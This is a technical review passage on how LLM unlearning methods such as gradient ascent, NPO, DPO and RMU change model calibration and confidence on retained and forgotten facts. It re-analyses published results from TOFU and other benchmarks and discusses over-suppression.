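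At 5%, ECE more than doubled for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. At 10%, it was 2.6 times its original value for NPO, 3.4 times for gradient difference and 5.4 times for gradient ascent. The number of bins doesn't explain these increases, since ECE for these methods hardly changes between 10 and 100 bins. ECE can fairly be called "similarly low" for all four methods at 1%, but only for DPO at 5% and 10%.

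Shukla and Modi's tables don't include average confidence, so they don't directly show whether the models became overconfident or underconfident. But if a model's confidence is above its accuracy at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, regardless of the number of bins. For gradient ascent at 10%, ECE was 0.209 with 10, 20, 33 and 100 bins. The top option of four always has at least 25% confidence, and this model was right 23.5% of the time, so it was probably overconfident throughout, with an average confidence of about 44%.

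The ECE for gradient difference is nearly as stable, at 0.133 with 10 bins and 0.136 with 100. Its accuracy was 47.6%, so if it too was overconfident, its average confidence was about 61%. A very underconfident model with an average confidence of 34% would fit equally well, but this seems less likely because confidence would then have dropped about 35 points while accuracy dropped 22.

DPO kept ECE low at every size, but its confidence seems to have become less informative. Shukla and Modi don't report AUROC, which would settle this, but the Brier score allows a rough check. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ always gives its chosen option probability $a$ and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its expected Brier score is

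$$B_{const} = 1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}$$

Before unlearning, with $a = 0.694$, the constant model would score 0.487 and the measured score was 0.410, an advantage of 0.077. After DPO at 10%, the constant model would score 0.678 and the measured score was 0.648, an advantage of only 0.030. Most of what the model's probabilities had added beyond its average accuracy was therefore gone. At 1%, the four methods kept about three quarters of the original advantage. NPO at 10% has a worse ECE than DPO (0.101 against 0.052) but a better Brier score (0.601 against 0.648), so a developer's choice between them would depend on the measure used.

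### How much of the damage comes from unlearning?

At 1%, four different losses produced almost the same retained accuracy, between 0.569 and 0.591, after training on only 40 questions. Such a uniform drop suggests a shared cause. One candidate is the 4-bit storage, if the unlearned models were still in that form when Shukla and Modi tested them. They cite earlier work reporting that training with 4-bit storage performs about as well as full precision, but they don't report results for the original model in 4-bit form without unlearning. Without that control, we can't rule out that compression caused some of the lost accuracy and change in confidence.

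Differences between training runs matter too. On the retained questions, the reference model for the 10% split scored 0.639, while the model trained on all 200 authors scored 0.694. Both were trained on the 180 retained authors for the same number of epochs, so they should know the same facts about them. Smaller gaps elsewhere in the table may therefore not mean much, particularly as Shukla and Modi give no error bars. The tripling of ECE for gradient difference is well outside this range.

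### The forgotten authors

**Forgotten authors**

| Model | Acc., 1% | ECE, 1% | Brier, 1% | Acc., 5% | ECE, 5% | Brier, 5% | Acc., 10% | ECE, 10% | Brier, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.675 | 0.174 | 0.472 | 0.705 | 0.082 | 0.376 | 0.672 | 0.068 | 0.432 |
| Retrained reference | 0.550 | 0.212 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 0.067 | 0.470 | 0.586 | 0.083 | 0.548 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.400 | 0.266 | 0.715 | 0.510 | 0.129 | 0.634 | 0.206 | 0.245 | 0.860 |
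| Gradient difference | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.701 | 0.505 | 0.109 | 0.653 | 0.474 | 0.136 | 0.687 |
| NPO | 0.400 | 0.245 | 0.704 | 0.530 | 0.128 | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.108 | 0.596 |
| DPO | 0.400 | 0.212 | 0.659 | 0.530 | 0.052 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.046 | 0.613 |

The retrained references scored between 0.550 and 0.640 on authors they had never seen, far above the 0.25 expected by chance. All twelve unlearned models scored lower than the references. This looks at first like over-suppression, in which unlearning leaves the model worse on the forgotten facts than if it had never learned them.

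At 5% and 10%, though, a general decline on TOFU explains it better than the forgetting of particular people. NPO at 5% lost 17.5 points on the forgotten authors and 14.7 on the retained ones. At 10%, gradient difference, NPO and DPO all lost more on the retained authors (17 to 22 points) than on the forgotten ones (14 to 20). The loss is selective only at 1%, with 25 to 28 points lost on the forgotten authors and about 10 on the others, and that result rests on 40 questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how calibration would change under a cleaner unlearning method that removed the target and left the rest alone.

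From chance alone, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to roughly 0.19 on 40 questions, 0.09 on 200 and 0.06 on 400. Every result at 1% is therefore too noisy to use. At 5% and 10%, the references and DPO are consistent with good calibration or close to it, while the other three methods are above the chance level, though in some cases only slightly. Gradient ascent at 10% is the clear failure. It answered 20.6% of the forgotten questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.245 whether Shukla and Modi used 10 or 20 bins, so its average confidence was probably about 45%.

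The 10% results also contain some oddities. The forget split has 400 questions, and the original model's accuracy of 0.672 matches 269 right answers. But no number of right answers out of 400 gives the reference model's 0.586 (234 would give 0.585 and 235 would give 0.5875) or the accuracy of any of the four unlearned models. A set of 350 questions would fit all five figures, so these models may have been tested on a different number of questions from the original. Shukla and Modi also define a ratio as F1 (a score similar to accuracy) divided by the share of answers that rely on shortcuts, but their figures stop matching this formula at 10%. For the original model on the forgotten authors, the ratio should be 0.77, but they report 0.321. The large differences in ECE would probably remain after a correction, but the small ones might not.

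### Clues in the options

The references can do so well because the options often contain clues, as in the question about an author's writing on parenting. Two more of the four examples in Shukla and Modi have this flaw. One asks why Yigal Abramovitz is known for his humour. Two wrong options are about thrillers and brooding poetry, the third mentions slapstick, and the right one is much longer and describes how he finds humour in everyday situations. Another asks how Catherine Marianne Pfeiffer's upbringing features in her work. The three wrong options all begin with the same phrase about her parents' careers, while the right one is worded differently and mentions Toronto. By contrast, a question about which award Alejandro Cordero Rodriguez won offers four equally plausible invented prizes, so a reader who hasn't learned the answer can only guess.

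Good calibration on this test therefore doesn't require knowing anything about the author. The 5% reference had never read about the people in the test, but its accuracy was 0.640 and its ECE was 0.067, which is within the range that chance would produce. Its confidence on the test wouldn't show whether it knew the answers to the same questions asked without options.

### The reliability paradox

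Shukla and Modi make a stronger claim about decision rules, the features of a question that a model uses to choose its answer. They borrow the term "reliability paradox" from Bihani and Rayz, who found in 2024 that text classifiers could be well calibrated while relying on superficial cues. To test for such reliance after unlearning, Shukla and Modi looked for words that both influenced the model's answer and correlated with a particular answer across the dataset.

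To find the influential words, they used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves in small steps to the real question $x$. At each step it measures how much a small change in token $i$ would change $M_y$, the model's score for the letter it chose, and it adds up the results:

$$IG(x_i) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M_y(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

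They approximated the integral with 50 steps and kept the ten tokens with the largest values for each question. They then computed local mutual information (LMI), which scores how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $y$, the letter of the right option:

$$LMI(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y|w)}{p(y)}$$

For each letter, they put the top 5% of words on a list of possible shortcuts. They counted an answer as shortcut-cued if at least one of the ten influential tokens was on the list for the chosen letter. They argue that a word like "does" carries no information about a particular author, so a model influenced by it is using a pattern in the dataset rather than knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers that were shortcut-cued.

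| Model | Retained, 1% | Retained, 5% | Retained, 10% | Forgotten, 1% | Forgotten, 5% | Forgotten, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Before unlearning | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Retrained reference | 87.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Gradient difference | 85.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
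| NPO | 85.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| DPO | 85.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

Shukla and Modi point to DPO on the retained authors at 10%, where the share rises by 7.5 points while ECE stays low. But the share also rises by 5 points for the retrained reference in the same column, and unlearning can't explain that increase because the reference never went through it. At 5%, the reference has a higher share than any unlearned model. On the forgotten authors, the unlearned models exceed the reference by 7.5 to 12.5 points at 10%, but at 1% they match it exactly, and both are below the original model. Shukla and Modi acknowledge in their discussion that at 1% the models mostly rely on fewer shortcut cues, which doesn't fit well with their general conclusion that reliance increases.

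These differences are also small in absolute terms. Shukla and Modi don't state how many questions they analysed, but all 42 shares in the table are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 questions worth 2.5 points each. With 3,600 questions, nearly all the shares would fall between those multiples. If there were 40 questions, DPO's 7.5-point rise is three questions, its lead over the reference is one, and the standard error for a share near 87.5% is about 5 points.

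The LMI values support the same conclusion. The word "Does", in one of the examples, has an LMI of 0.058. Even if half of all questions contained the word, about 35% of those would need to have the same right letter to produce that value, instead of the 25% expected when the options are in random order. That would practically never happen by chance over 1,800 questions, but over 20 questions it would take only seven with the same letter.

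The measure gives a share of 80% to 85% even for the model that had never seen TOFU, which Shukla and Modi describe as unable to exploit cues specific to the dataset, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. The share is probably high because LMI multiplies the strength of an association by how often the word occurs, which favours common words. A word that occurs in 20% of questions, where A is the right answer 30% of the time, scores about 0.011. An author's name that occurs in 0.5% of questions, where A is always the right answer, scores only 0.007. A list full of words like "does", "about" and "in" will overlap with the influential tokens of almost any question. If each of the ten tokens had just a 15% chance of being on the list, at least one would be on it in 80% of cases.

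Shukla and Modi call the share a comparative measure and only partial evidence of shortcut use. They say that other cut-offs leave the ranking of the models unchanged, but they give no figures. They are right that low ECE doesn't establish that a model answers for good reasons, though the references' scores on authors the references had never seen are better evidence for this than the shortcut shares. A more direct test would rewrite the wrong options to match the right one in length and style, then check whether accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.

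### What other studies measured on retained knowledge

Other studies have measured how much unlearned models still get right outside the forget set, and a few have looked at how they behave there, but none of them tested calibration.

General knowledge often survives unlearning better than the retained authors did in Shukla and Modi's experiment. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) used a range of existing methods to make Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters unlearn 10% of TOFU. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.480, 0.616 and 0.670 before unlearning, and it stayed within 0.02 of those values in every case but one, a variant of NPO that scored 0.553 on the 8-billion-parameter model. So a user who asks about chemistry may see little change in a model that has become much worse on invented authors. Confidence could still have shifted, for example if unlearning made every probability more extreme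 without changing which option ranked highest.

Methods that teach a model false replacements for the forgotten facts seem riskier. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried seven methods of making Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B forget 200 real public figures. They then measured how often the models answered without fabrication on HaluEval, a set of questions unrelated to those people.

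| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Fine-tuning on invented passages | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| AltPO (preference training on invented answers) | 0.454 | 0.566 |

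All three methods that train on invented facts lowered the HaluEval score on both models, mostly by a wide margin. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to fabricate that spreads beyond the forget set. They suspect that the refusal methods' gains on Llama-3-8B are an artefact, because a model that refuses too much can score well on HaluEval.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but a simple loss of ability could also produce their result, because they define the spillover as a higher chance of wrong answers on unrelated questions. Retained accuracy did fall sharply in these models. On Llama-3-8B it dropped from 0.921 to 0.410 with DPO towards invented facts, compared with 0.793 with gradient ascent. They measured accuracy and fabrication but not confidence. Measuring confidence on the same HaluEval questions would help separate the two explanations, since a model that has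 lost ability could still become less sure of itself, while one that has learned to fabricate would presumably state its false answers as firmly as its true ones.

Gu and colleagues came closer to measuring self-knowledge. They studied Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with WMDP biology as the subject to forget. They asked the models common-sense questions unrelated to the forget set, then asked them to judge their own answers, and recorded how often the answers and judgments agreed. Agreement was 87.9% before unlearning, 89.6% after RMU, and 89.0% and 91.5% after two other methods that scramble activations. Fine-tuning the RMU model further to say "I don't know" lowered agreement to 83.0%.

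These numbers suggest that RMU doesn't make a model doubt its own answers on common-sense questions, but they don't show that its trust in those answers is justified. A model that approved all its answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100% on agreement, and agreement could rise because the model had become less critical. Testing whether the trust is justified requires separate approval rates for right and wrong answers, which P(True) provides.

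*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports ECE for two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, but measures it before unlearning, to check whether their probabilities are trustworthy enough to measure knowledge with. On 200 test statements, ECE was 0.144 for Qwen and 0.077 for Gemma. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered these to 0.062 and 0.075. The constants were 1.6 and 1.3, and any constant above 1 makes a model less confident. A researcher who fits the constant on the original model and reuses it after unlearning assumes that calibration hasn't changed. In Shukla and Modi's results at 10%, it had changed for three of the four methods.

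No published study appears to report ECE on MMLU after unlearning, or the calibration of free-form answers or stated confidence on retained facts. There also appear to be no calibration measurements on retained facts for unlearned models with more than 8 billion parameters. Measuring ECE on MMLU would take almost no extra work, because the usual scoring already produces a probability for each option, from which both ECE and AUROC can be computed. Stated confidence could be measured with a method already used for ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asks each model how confident it is in its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and reports how far the Brier score has moved from that of the pretrained model. Running the same procedure before and after unlearning, and on a retrained reference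 model, would show whether the unlearned model's stated confidence still matches its accuracy.

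## What happens to confidence on the forgotten facts?

After unlearning, a model can be very confident in an irrelevant word, or it can give the right answer a far lower probability than a model that never learned it would. Common unlearning losses don't train the model to match the uncertainty of a reference model retrained without the forgotten facts, because measuring that uncertainty would require the retraining that developers want to avoid. The losses change the probabilities in other ways, and the result depends on how long training lasts.

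Most of the evidence below comes from the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, since four-option tests ignore everything except the four letters.

### Pushing the right answer down

A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If gradient ascent could move the logits directly, one step of size $\eta$ would change the logit of the right token $y$, and of every other token $j$, by

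$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability. The right token's logit falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that the token already has, so the likeliest wrong token gains the most and pulls further ahead of the others.

Suppose a model splits its probability among three genres for Carmen Montenegro and initially gives the right one 80%. The table tracks these probabilities with $\eta = 1$. The last column gives the entropy in nats (using the natural logarithm), $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (1.10 for three tokens).

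| Steps | Historical (right) | Romance | Crime | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 51% | 40% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 12% | 81% | 8% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 98% | 2% | 0.12 |

The model becomes less certain at first, then more certain than it was before. After five steps it is as confident in the wrong genre as it had been in the right one. Real unlearning changes parameters that all questions share, and a retain term partly counteracts those changes, so actual probabilities won't follow these numbers. But the example shows why suppressing an answer doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) also notes that the lost probability may shift to one other token, such as a close synonym.

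Gu and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO sharply reduced the entropy of a model's first-token predictions on WMDP's biology questions. The highest logits belonged to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant, and the correct answer had a very low probability. The original model and the RMU model had smaller top logits and no such concentration. This helps explain why, in the same paper's refusal tests, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO picked an "I don't know" option about as often as an irrelevant sentence in the same position.

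These models were badly damaged, however. The NPO model answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model and 1,597 for RMU, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 43.7. The low entropy may therefore result from general damage rather than from forgetting biology. Measuring entropy on unrelated questions too would help distinguish these explanations.

Gu and colleagues attribute the concentration to losses that grow without limit. Gradient ascent has such a loss, but NPO's loss has a floor. A better explanation for NPO may be that its gradient shrinks too slowly, which the numbers further down support.

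In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a "probability seesaw effect". They compared the five most likely next tokens in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B before and after the models unlearned invented private details. Llama-2 started with several plausible candidates. Lowering the probability of the top one raised that of the runner-up, which could be just as sensitive. Further training lowered that too, until the probability was spread over random tokens. Gemma started with one dominant token, and unlearning flattened its distribution directly.

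Gu and colleagues found that probability peaked on a few odd tokens, while Xu and colleagues found that it spread over random ones. The difference could come from the models, the data or the length of training, since the three-genre example is flatter before it becomes peaked. In both studies the probability went to tokens that had nothing to do with the question. When asked for the mailing address of the fictional Carlos Rivera, the *ReLearn* paper's NPO model repeated the word "at".

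Fluency after unlearning also depends on the retain term. In the *ReLearn* experiments, GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers to forgotten questions at 4.90 out of 5 before unlearning, 1.12 after NPO with the ordinary retain term, and 4.65 after NPO with a retain term that keeps the model's probabilities on retained data close to the original's. The damage was easy to miss on MMLU, where the accuracy of the gradient ascent and NPO models was within one percentage point of the original's, although their answers on the forgotten subject were mostly repetition.

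*NPO+ENT*, a variant of NPO that *Leak@$k$* (2025) tests on TOFU, deliberately makes the model more certain by adding the entropy of its predictions to the loss being minimised. The model then gives less varied answers, so a user who samples many times is less likely to see the forgotten one. This may help with privacy, but it works against calibration because the model becomes more confident in whatever it says instead.

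Refusal training moves probability to a sentence such as "I do not know the answer." If that sentence takes 95% of the probability, the three genres might share the remaining 5% in their old proportions of 80, 15 and 5. A multiple-choice test would rescale those shares, which would restore the original confidence. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a model answered 70.7% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after refusal training, compared with 71.1% before. Unlike refusal training, DPO also directly lowers the probability of the right answer.

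### RMU: lower logits, but perhaps not lower confidence

RMU's loss contains no answers at all, so its effect on confidence is indirect. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, derive it in three steps. They start by assuming that unlearning succeeds, so that every token of a forgotten text has the activation $c\,u + \epsilon$ at the chosen layer, where $c\,u$ is RMU's fixed random target and $\epsilon$ is a small normally distributed error with variance $v$. They then write $g$ for the layers above and $W$ for the matrix that turns the last activations into logits, which gives logits of $W g(c\,u + \epsilon)$. Because $\epsilon$ is small, they approximate $g$ by a straight line near $z = c\,u$ and get

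$$\text{logits} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(W g(z),\; v\,W\,\nabla g(z)^\top \nabla g(z)\,W^\top\right)$$

The logits then depend on the random target and noise, but no longer on the question. Dang and colleagues interpret this randomness as low confidence, which would produce wrong or nonsensical answers.

The last inference doesn't follow from the formula, because the average logits, $W g(z)$, are the same for every forgotten question but need not be flat. If the upper layers turn $z$ into a strong preference for one token, the model will confidently predict that token on every forgotten question. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes this consequence of RMU, which collapses the forgotten texts' activations to a single point. The later layers must then treat two different people alike, for example by giving both the same occupation or no answer.

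Whether RMU lowers confidence therefore has to be tested. Dang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B answer 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, generated 30 tokens for each, and recorded the largest logit at every token. These logits were lower and less spread out after RMU than in the original model. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% in biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% in cybersecurity, both close to chance.

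But lower logits don't necessarily mean lower confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 8 give the top token a probability of 79%, and so do logits of 5, 3 and 3. The result is therefore consistent with lower confidence but doesn't establish it. If the RMU model still put 60% probability on its chosen option while getting 29% of the questions right, it would be badly overconfident. Reporting the probability of the chosen option and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same questions would show how confident the model is and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

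The strength of the effect also depends on the constant $c$. Raising it aligned the activations more closely with $u$ and lowered WMDP accuracy faster, but also significantly lowered MMLU accuracy. In the middle and later layers, RMU hardly worked with the usual value of 6.5, because the activations there were already longer than the target. Any finding about RMU and confidence therefore applies to a specific layer and value of $c$.

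### Training towards maximum entropy

Some methods aim for uncertainty directly. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that the retrained reference is a poor target because it hallucinates. They asked the reference model for TOFU's 10% split about the authors it had never seen, and GPT-4o classed 74% of its replies as hallucinations. For example, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents are a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, but the reference described them as a makeup artist and a research scientist. Yuan and colleagues point out that a person who has asked for deletion can't tell whether such a reply results from the unlearning, and may have to reveal the truth to correct it.

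Their alternative is to make every next token as uncertain as possible. The forget loss is the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's distribution $p_t$ at each position $t$ and the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary $V$:

$$L_{ME} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} KL(p_t\,\|\,U)\right], \qquad KL(p_t\,\|\,U) = \log|V| - H(p_t)$$

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum, which is zero. A model that reached zero would give each option on a four-option test a probability of 25%.

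In free text, however, a uniform distribution also erases the model's knowledge of what kind of word comes next. A model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro should be unsure which genre follows "Carmen Montenegro mainly writes", but still fairly sure that the next word is a genre. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the uniform distribution gives "romance" and a comma the same probability, 0.003%. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) therefore raises entropy only at the tokens that carry the fact, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* flattens only the highest logits.

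*BLADE* (2026) adds a stopping point. With $H_{max} = \log|V|$ for the highest possible entropy, and $\tau$ for a fraction between 0 and 1, its forget loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L_{BLADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; \tau H_{max} - H(p_t)\right)$$

The loss stops acting on a token once its entropy reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the maximum. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the maximum is 10.4 nats. With $\tau = 0.5$, training on a token would stop at 5.2 nats, the entropy of an even spread over about 179 tokens. Someone still has to choose $\tau$, and an even spread over 179 tokens could be far too much uncertainty about a genre but too little about a surname.

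When Gu and colleagues applied Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy method to Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 54.0, and its number of correct answers to general questions fell from 1,591 to 1,496. These drops were much smaller than with NPO but larger than with RMU. The model also hardly ever gave an answer like "I don't know."

Unlearning can worsen calibration on retained material even when accuracy barely changes. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types of request, called intents, and then made it unlearn four of them. With uniformization, a control that evens out the probabilities, accuracy on the remaining intents changed by only 0.2 percentage points, but ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.072. ECE rose by 0.003 with NPO and by 0.013 with gradient ascent. These results add a second set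 of direct measurements to Shukla and Modi's on retained questions, although sorting short messages is a different task from recalling facts about people.

### Worse than ignorant: the twelve-city example

Over-suppression means giving the forgotten answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it would. For example, a model might have to predict which of twelve cities a person was born in. A model with no information about her gives each city a probability of 1/12. An over-suppressing model might lower the true city's logit by 8 and leave the other eleven unchanged.

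| | Ignorant model | Over-suppressing model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true city | 8.3% | 0.003% |
| Probability of each other city | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy of the top guess | 8.3% | 0% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Log-probability of the true city (nats) | −2.5 | −10.4 |
| Least likely city | No pattern | The true one |

Anyone who can read the second model's probabilities can recover the forgotten birthplace by choosing the least likely city, so the probabilities identify it as clearly as they did before unlearning. The model is also confidently wrong about the true city, because it gives that city almost no probability when an ignorant model would give it one chance in twelve.

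Expected calibration error (ECE) barely reflects the problem because it is computed only from the model's top guess. A model that gives its top guess 9.1% confidence and is always wrong has an ECE of only 0.09. The log-probability of the true answer is much more sensitive.

Someone needs a list of candidates to recover the fact this way, because otherwise the true city is one of thousands of improbable tokens. But many private facts, such as a diagnosis or a religion, come from short lists.

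Some training targets come close to building in over-suppression. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model to match its own original probabilities, except that the target demotes the memorised token. If the demotion goes far enough, the twelve cities end up as in the right-hand column above. A second version demotes the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, which could hide the answer among other demoted cities. But if the original model was 99% sure of the true city and the share is 90%, the group contains only that city, and the two versions are the same.

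### Measuring over-suppression against a model that never learned the facts

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested for over-suppression using 156 people with invented names, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million) on the birthplaces of 108 of these people until both models answered almost perfectly. The models then had to forget 48 of the 108 and retain the other 60. No model was trained on the remaining 48 people, who served as controls. The retrained reference learned only the birthplaces of the 60 retained people.

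To compare methods fairly, Kaleem stopped each one at the earliest checkpoint where accuracy on the forgotten people was at most 15%, accuracy on the retained people was at least 80% of its original value, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was at most 1.2 times the original.

On GPT-2, the reference model gave the true city of a forgotten person an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, while two NPO models gave −33 and −36. On Qwen3, the reference model gave −11.4 nats. Three NPO models were 23 to 46 nats lower, and the RMU model was 8 nats lower, which corresponds to a probability about 3,000 times smaller.

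Part of each gap comes from general damage, because unlearning also lowered the true city's probability for the control people. Subtracting that part leaves the drop specific to forgotten people. All values in the table are average differences in nats.

| Model and method | Control people, compared with the reference | Extra drop for forgotten people | Total for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
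| GPT-2, NPO, run 1 | −15.9 | −7.8 | −23.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO, run 2 | −16.8 | −9.7 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 1 | −11.4 | −26.2 | −37.6 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 2 | −14.6 | −31.5 | −46.1 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 3 | −10.0 | −13.2 | −23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

On GPT-2, about two thirds of NPO's effect also appeared for people the model had never heard of, while RMU's smaller effect was nearly all specific to the forgotten people. The extra drop for the forgotten people was statistically clear for every unlearned model and, at least on GPT-2, well beyond the differences between training runs. When Kaleem compared the forgotten people's scores with the reference's, AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For two further retrained references, it was between 0.44 and 0.56 on GPT-2 and between 0.37 and 0.63 on Qwen3.

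NPO may overshoot because its gradient weight shrinks too slowly as the answer's probability falls from its original value, which was close to 100% here. With the $\beta = 0.1$ that Kaleem used, the weight is still 0.88 when the true city reaches one chance in twelve, and 0.58 at the reference's level of −9 nats. It falls to 0.07 only at −33 nats, about where the GPT-2 models ended up. With $\beta = 1$, the weight would already be 0.15 at one chance in twelve. The loss compares the answer's probability only with its original value, not with the probability an uninformed model would give it.

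The reference model isn't evenly uncertain either. It scores −9.0 nats, whereas a model that gave each of the twelve cities an equal chance would score −2.5. The reference learned 60 birthplaces almost perfectly, which presumably made it quite sure about people it hadn't seen as well, yet it got only 2% to 6% of the forgotten people right. An unlearned model that matched it exactly would be just as overconfident. For self-knowledge, a better target would be to give each city an equal chance.

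These figures give the true city's probability but not its rank, so they don't show how often the least likely city would be the right one. The extra drop would reveal the answer if it fell on the true city alone, but not if it fell on all twelve cities whenever a forgotten name appeared. Ranking the cities for each person would show how often the true city comes last, and it needs no further training.

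The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and the models are tiny by current standards. Each fact is one token, and each model had only 48 people to forget. RMU never met the stopping conditions on GPT-2, so its result rests on one Qwen3 run that barely met them. NPO qualified on Qwen3 only after Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit to 1.35. A few extreme cases can also dominate averages of log-probabilities. Still, every model that qualified was below the reference, and Kaleem notes that Yang and Yeung found a gap of about 2.8 nats in a different test bed.

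A model that gives a fact very low probability may still encode it. Kaleem also ran NPO with the lower layers frozen, so whatever those layers encoded about the birthplaces is still there. These models gave the true city log-probabilities of −46 and −28 nats on GPT-2 and about −70 on Qwen3. For ordinary NPO and RMU, Kaleem's internal tests give conflicting evidence on whether the facts survive. Probes no longer find them, but the models relearn them unusually fast.

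### How much probability should unlearning remove?

Wu and Lim's suppression ratio compares the probability that unlearning removes with the amount that retraining removes. With $m(x)$ for the total probability a model gives to the forgotten intents on message $x$,

$$s = \frac{\sum_x \left[m_{full}(x) - m_{unl}(x)\right]}{\sum_x \left[m_{full}(x) - m_{ref}(x)\right]}$$

where *full* is the original model, *unl* the unlearned one and *ref* the retrained reference. Suppose the original gives the forgotten intents 0.90 and the reference gives them 0.30. An unlearned model at 0.42 has removed 0.48 of the required 0.60, so $s = 0.8$. A model at 0.05 has removed 0.85, so $s$ is about 1.4, and anything above 1 is over-suppression.

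The reference can keep so much probability because the options have descriptive names. A question about how long a transfer takes fits an option called "transfer timing" well, even if the model never saw an example of that intent. Wu and Lim's references recognised 21% to 32% of the bank messages from intents missing from their training data. When they replaced the names with meaningless codes, the figure fell to zero. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on how the question is asked, as it does in the four-option version of TOFU.

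Unlearning has to move probability to the right options as well as remove the right amount. Wu and Lim measure this with a progress score based on all the options. The score is 1 if the unlearned model matches the reference, 0 if it is no closer to the reference than the original model, and negative if it is further away. They used the bank messages to compare RMU with gradient ascent and SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model.

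| Method | Suppression ratio | Progress towards the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.04 |

RMU removed about as much probability as the other methods but shifted it to different options from those the reference favours. This would fit the collapse that *Forget What Comes Next* describes, in which different forgotten inputs all lead to the same output, though Wu and Lim don't test that explanation.

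Over-suppression appeared on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents from ten subject areas. Wu and Lim chose three settings with ratios near 1 on development data, but on new messages the ratios were 1.93, 1.61 and 1.18. Progress was −0.39, −0.17 and 0.17, so in two of the three cases unlearning left the model further from the reference than before. Over-suppression may happen more easily on this dataset because there is less to remove. For three of the deleted groups of intents, the reference still recognised 51% to 78% of the messages.

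The suppression ratio adds up probabilities over all messages, so removing too much on some can cancel out removing too little on others. It also can't detect the kind of over-suppression that Kaleem found, because probabilities of 0.01% and 0.0000000000001% are practically the same when subtracted from 100%. The ratio for Kaleem's NPO models would probably be close to 1. That is reasonable for someone who asks the model a single question, since neither model would name the true city. But someone who can read the probabilities and has a list of the twelve cities might still learn the answer, and only comparing log-probabilities would reveal that risk.

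## Are unlearned models overconfident about related people and topics?

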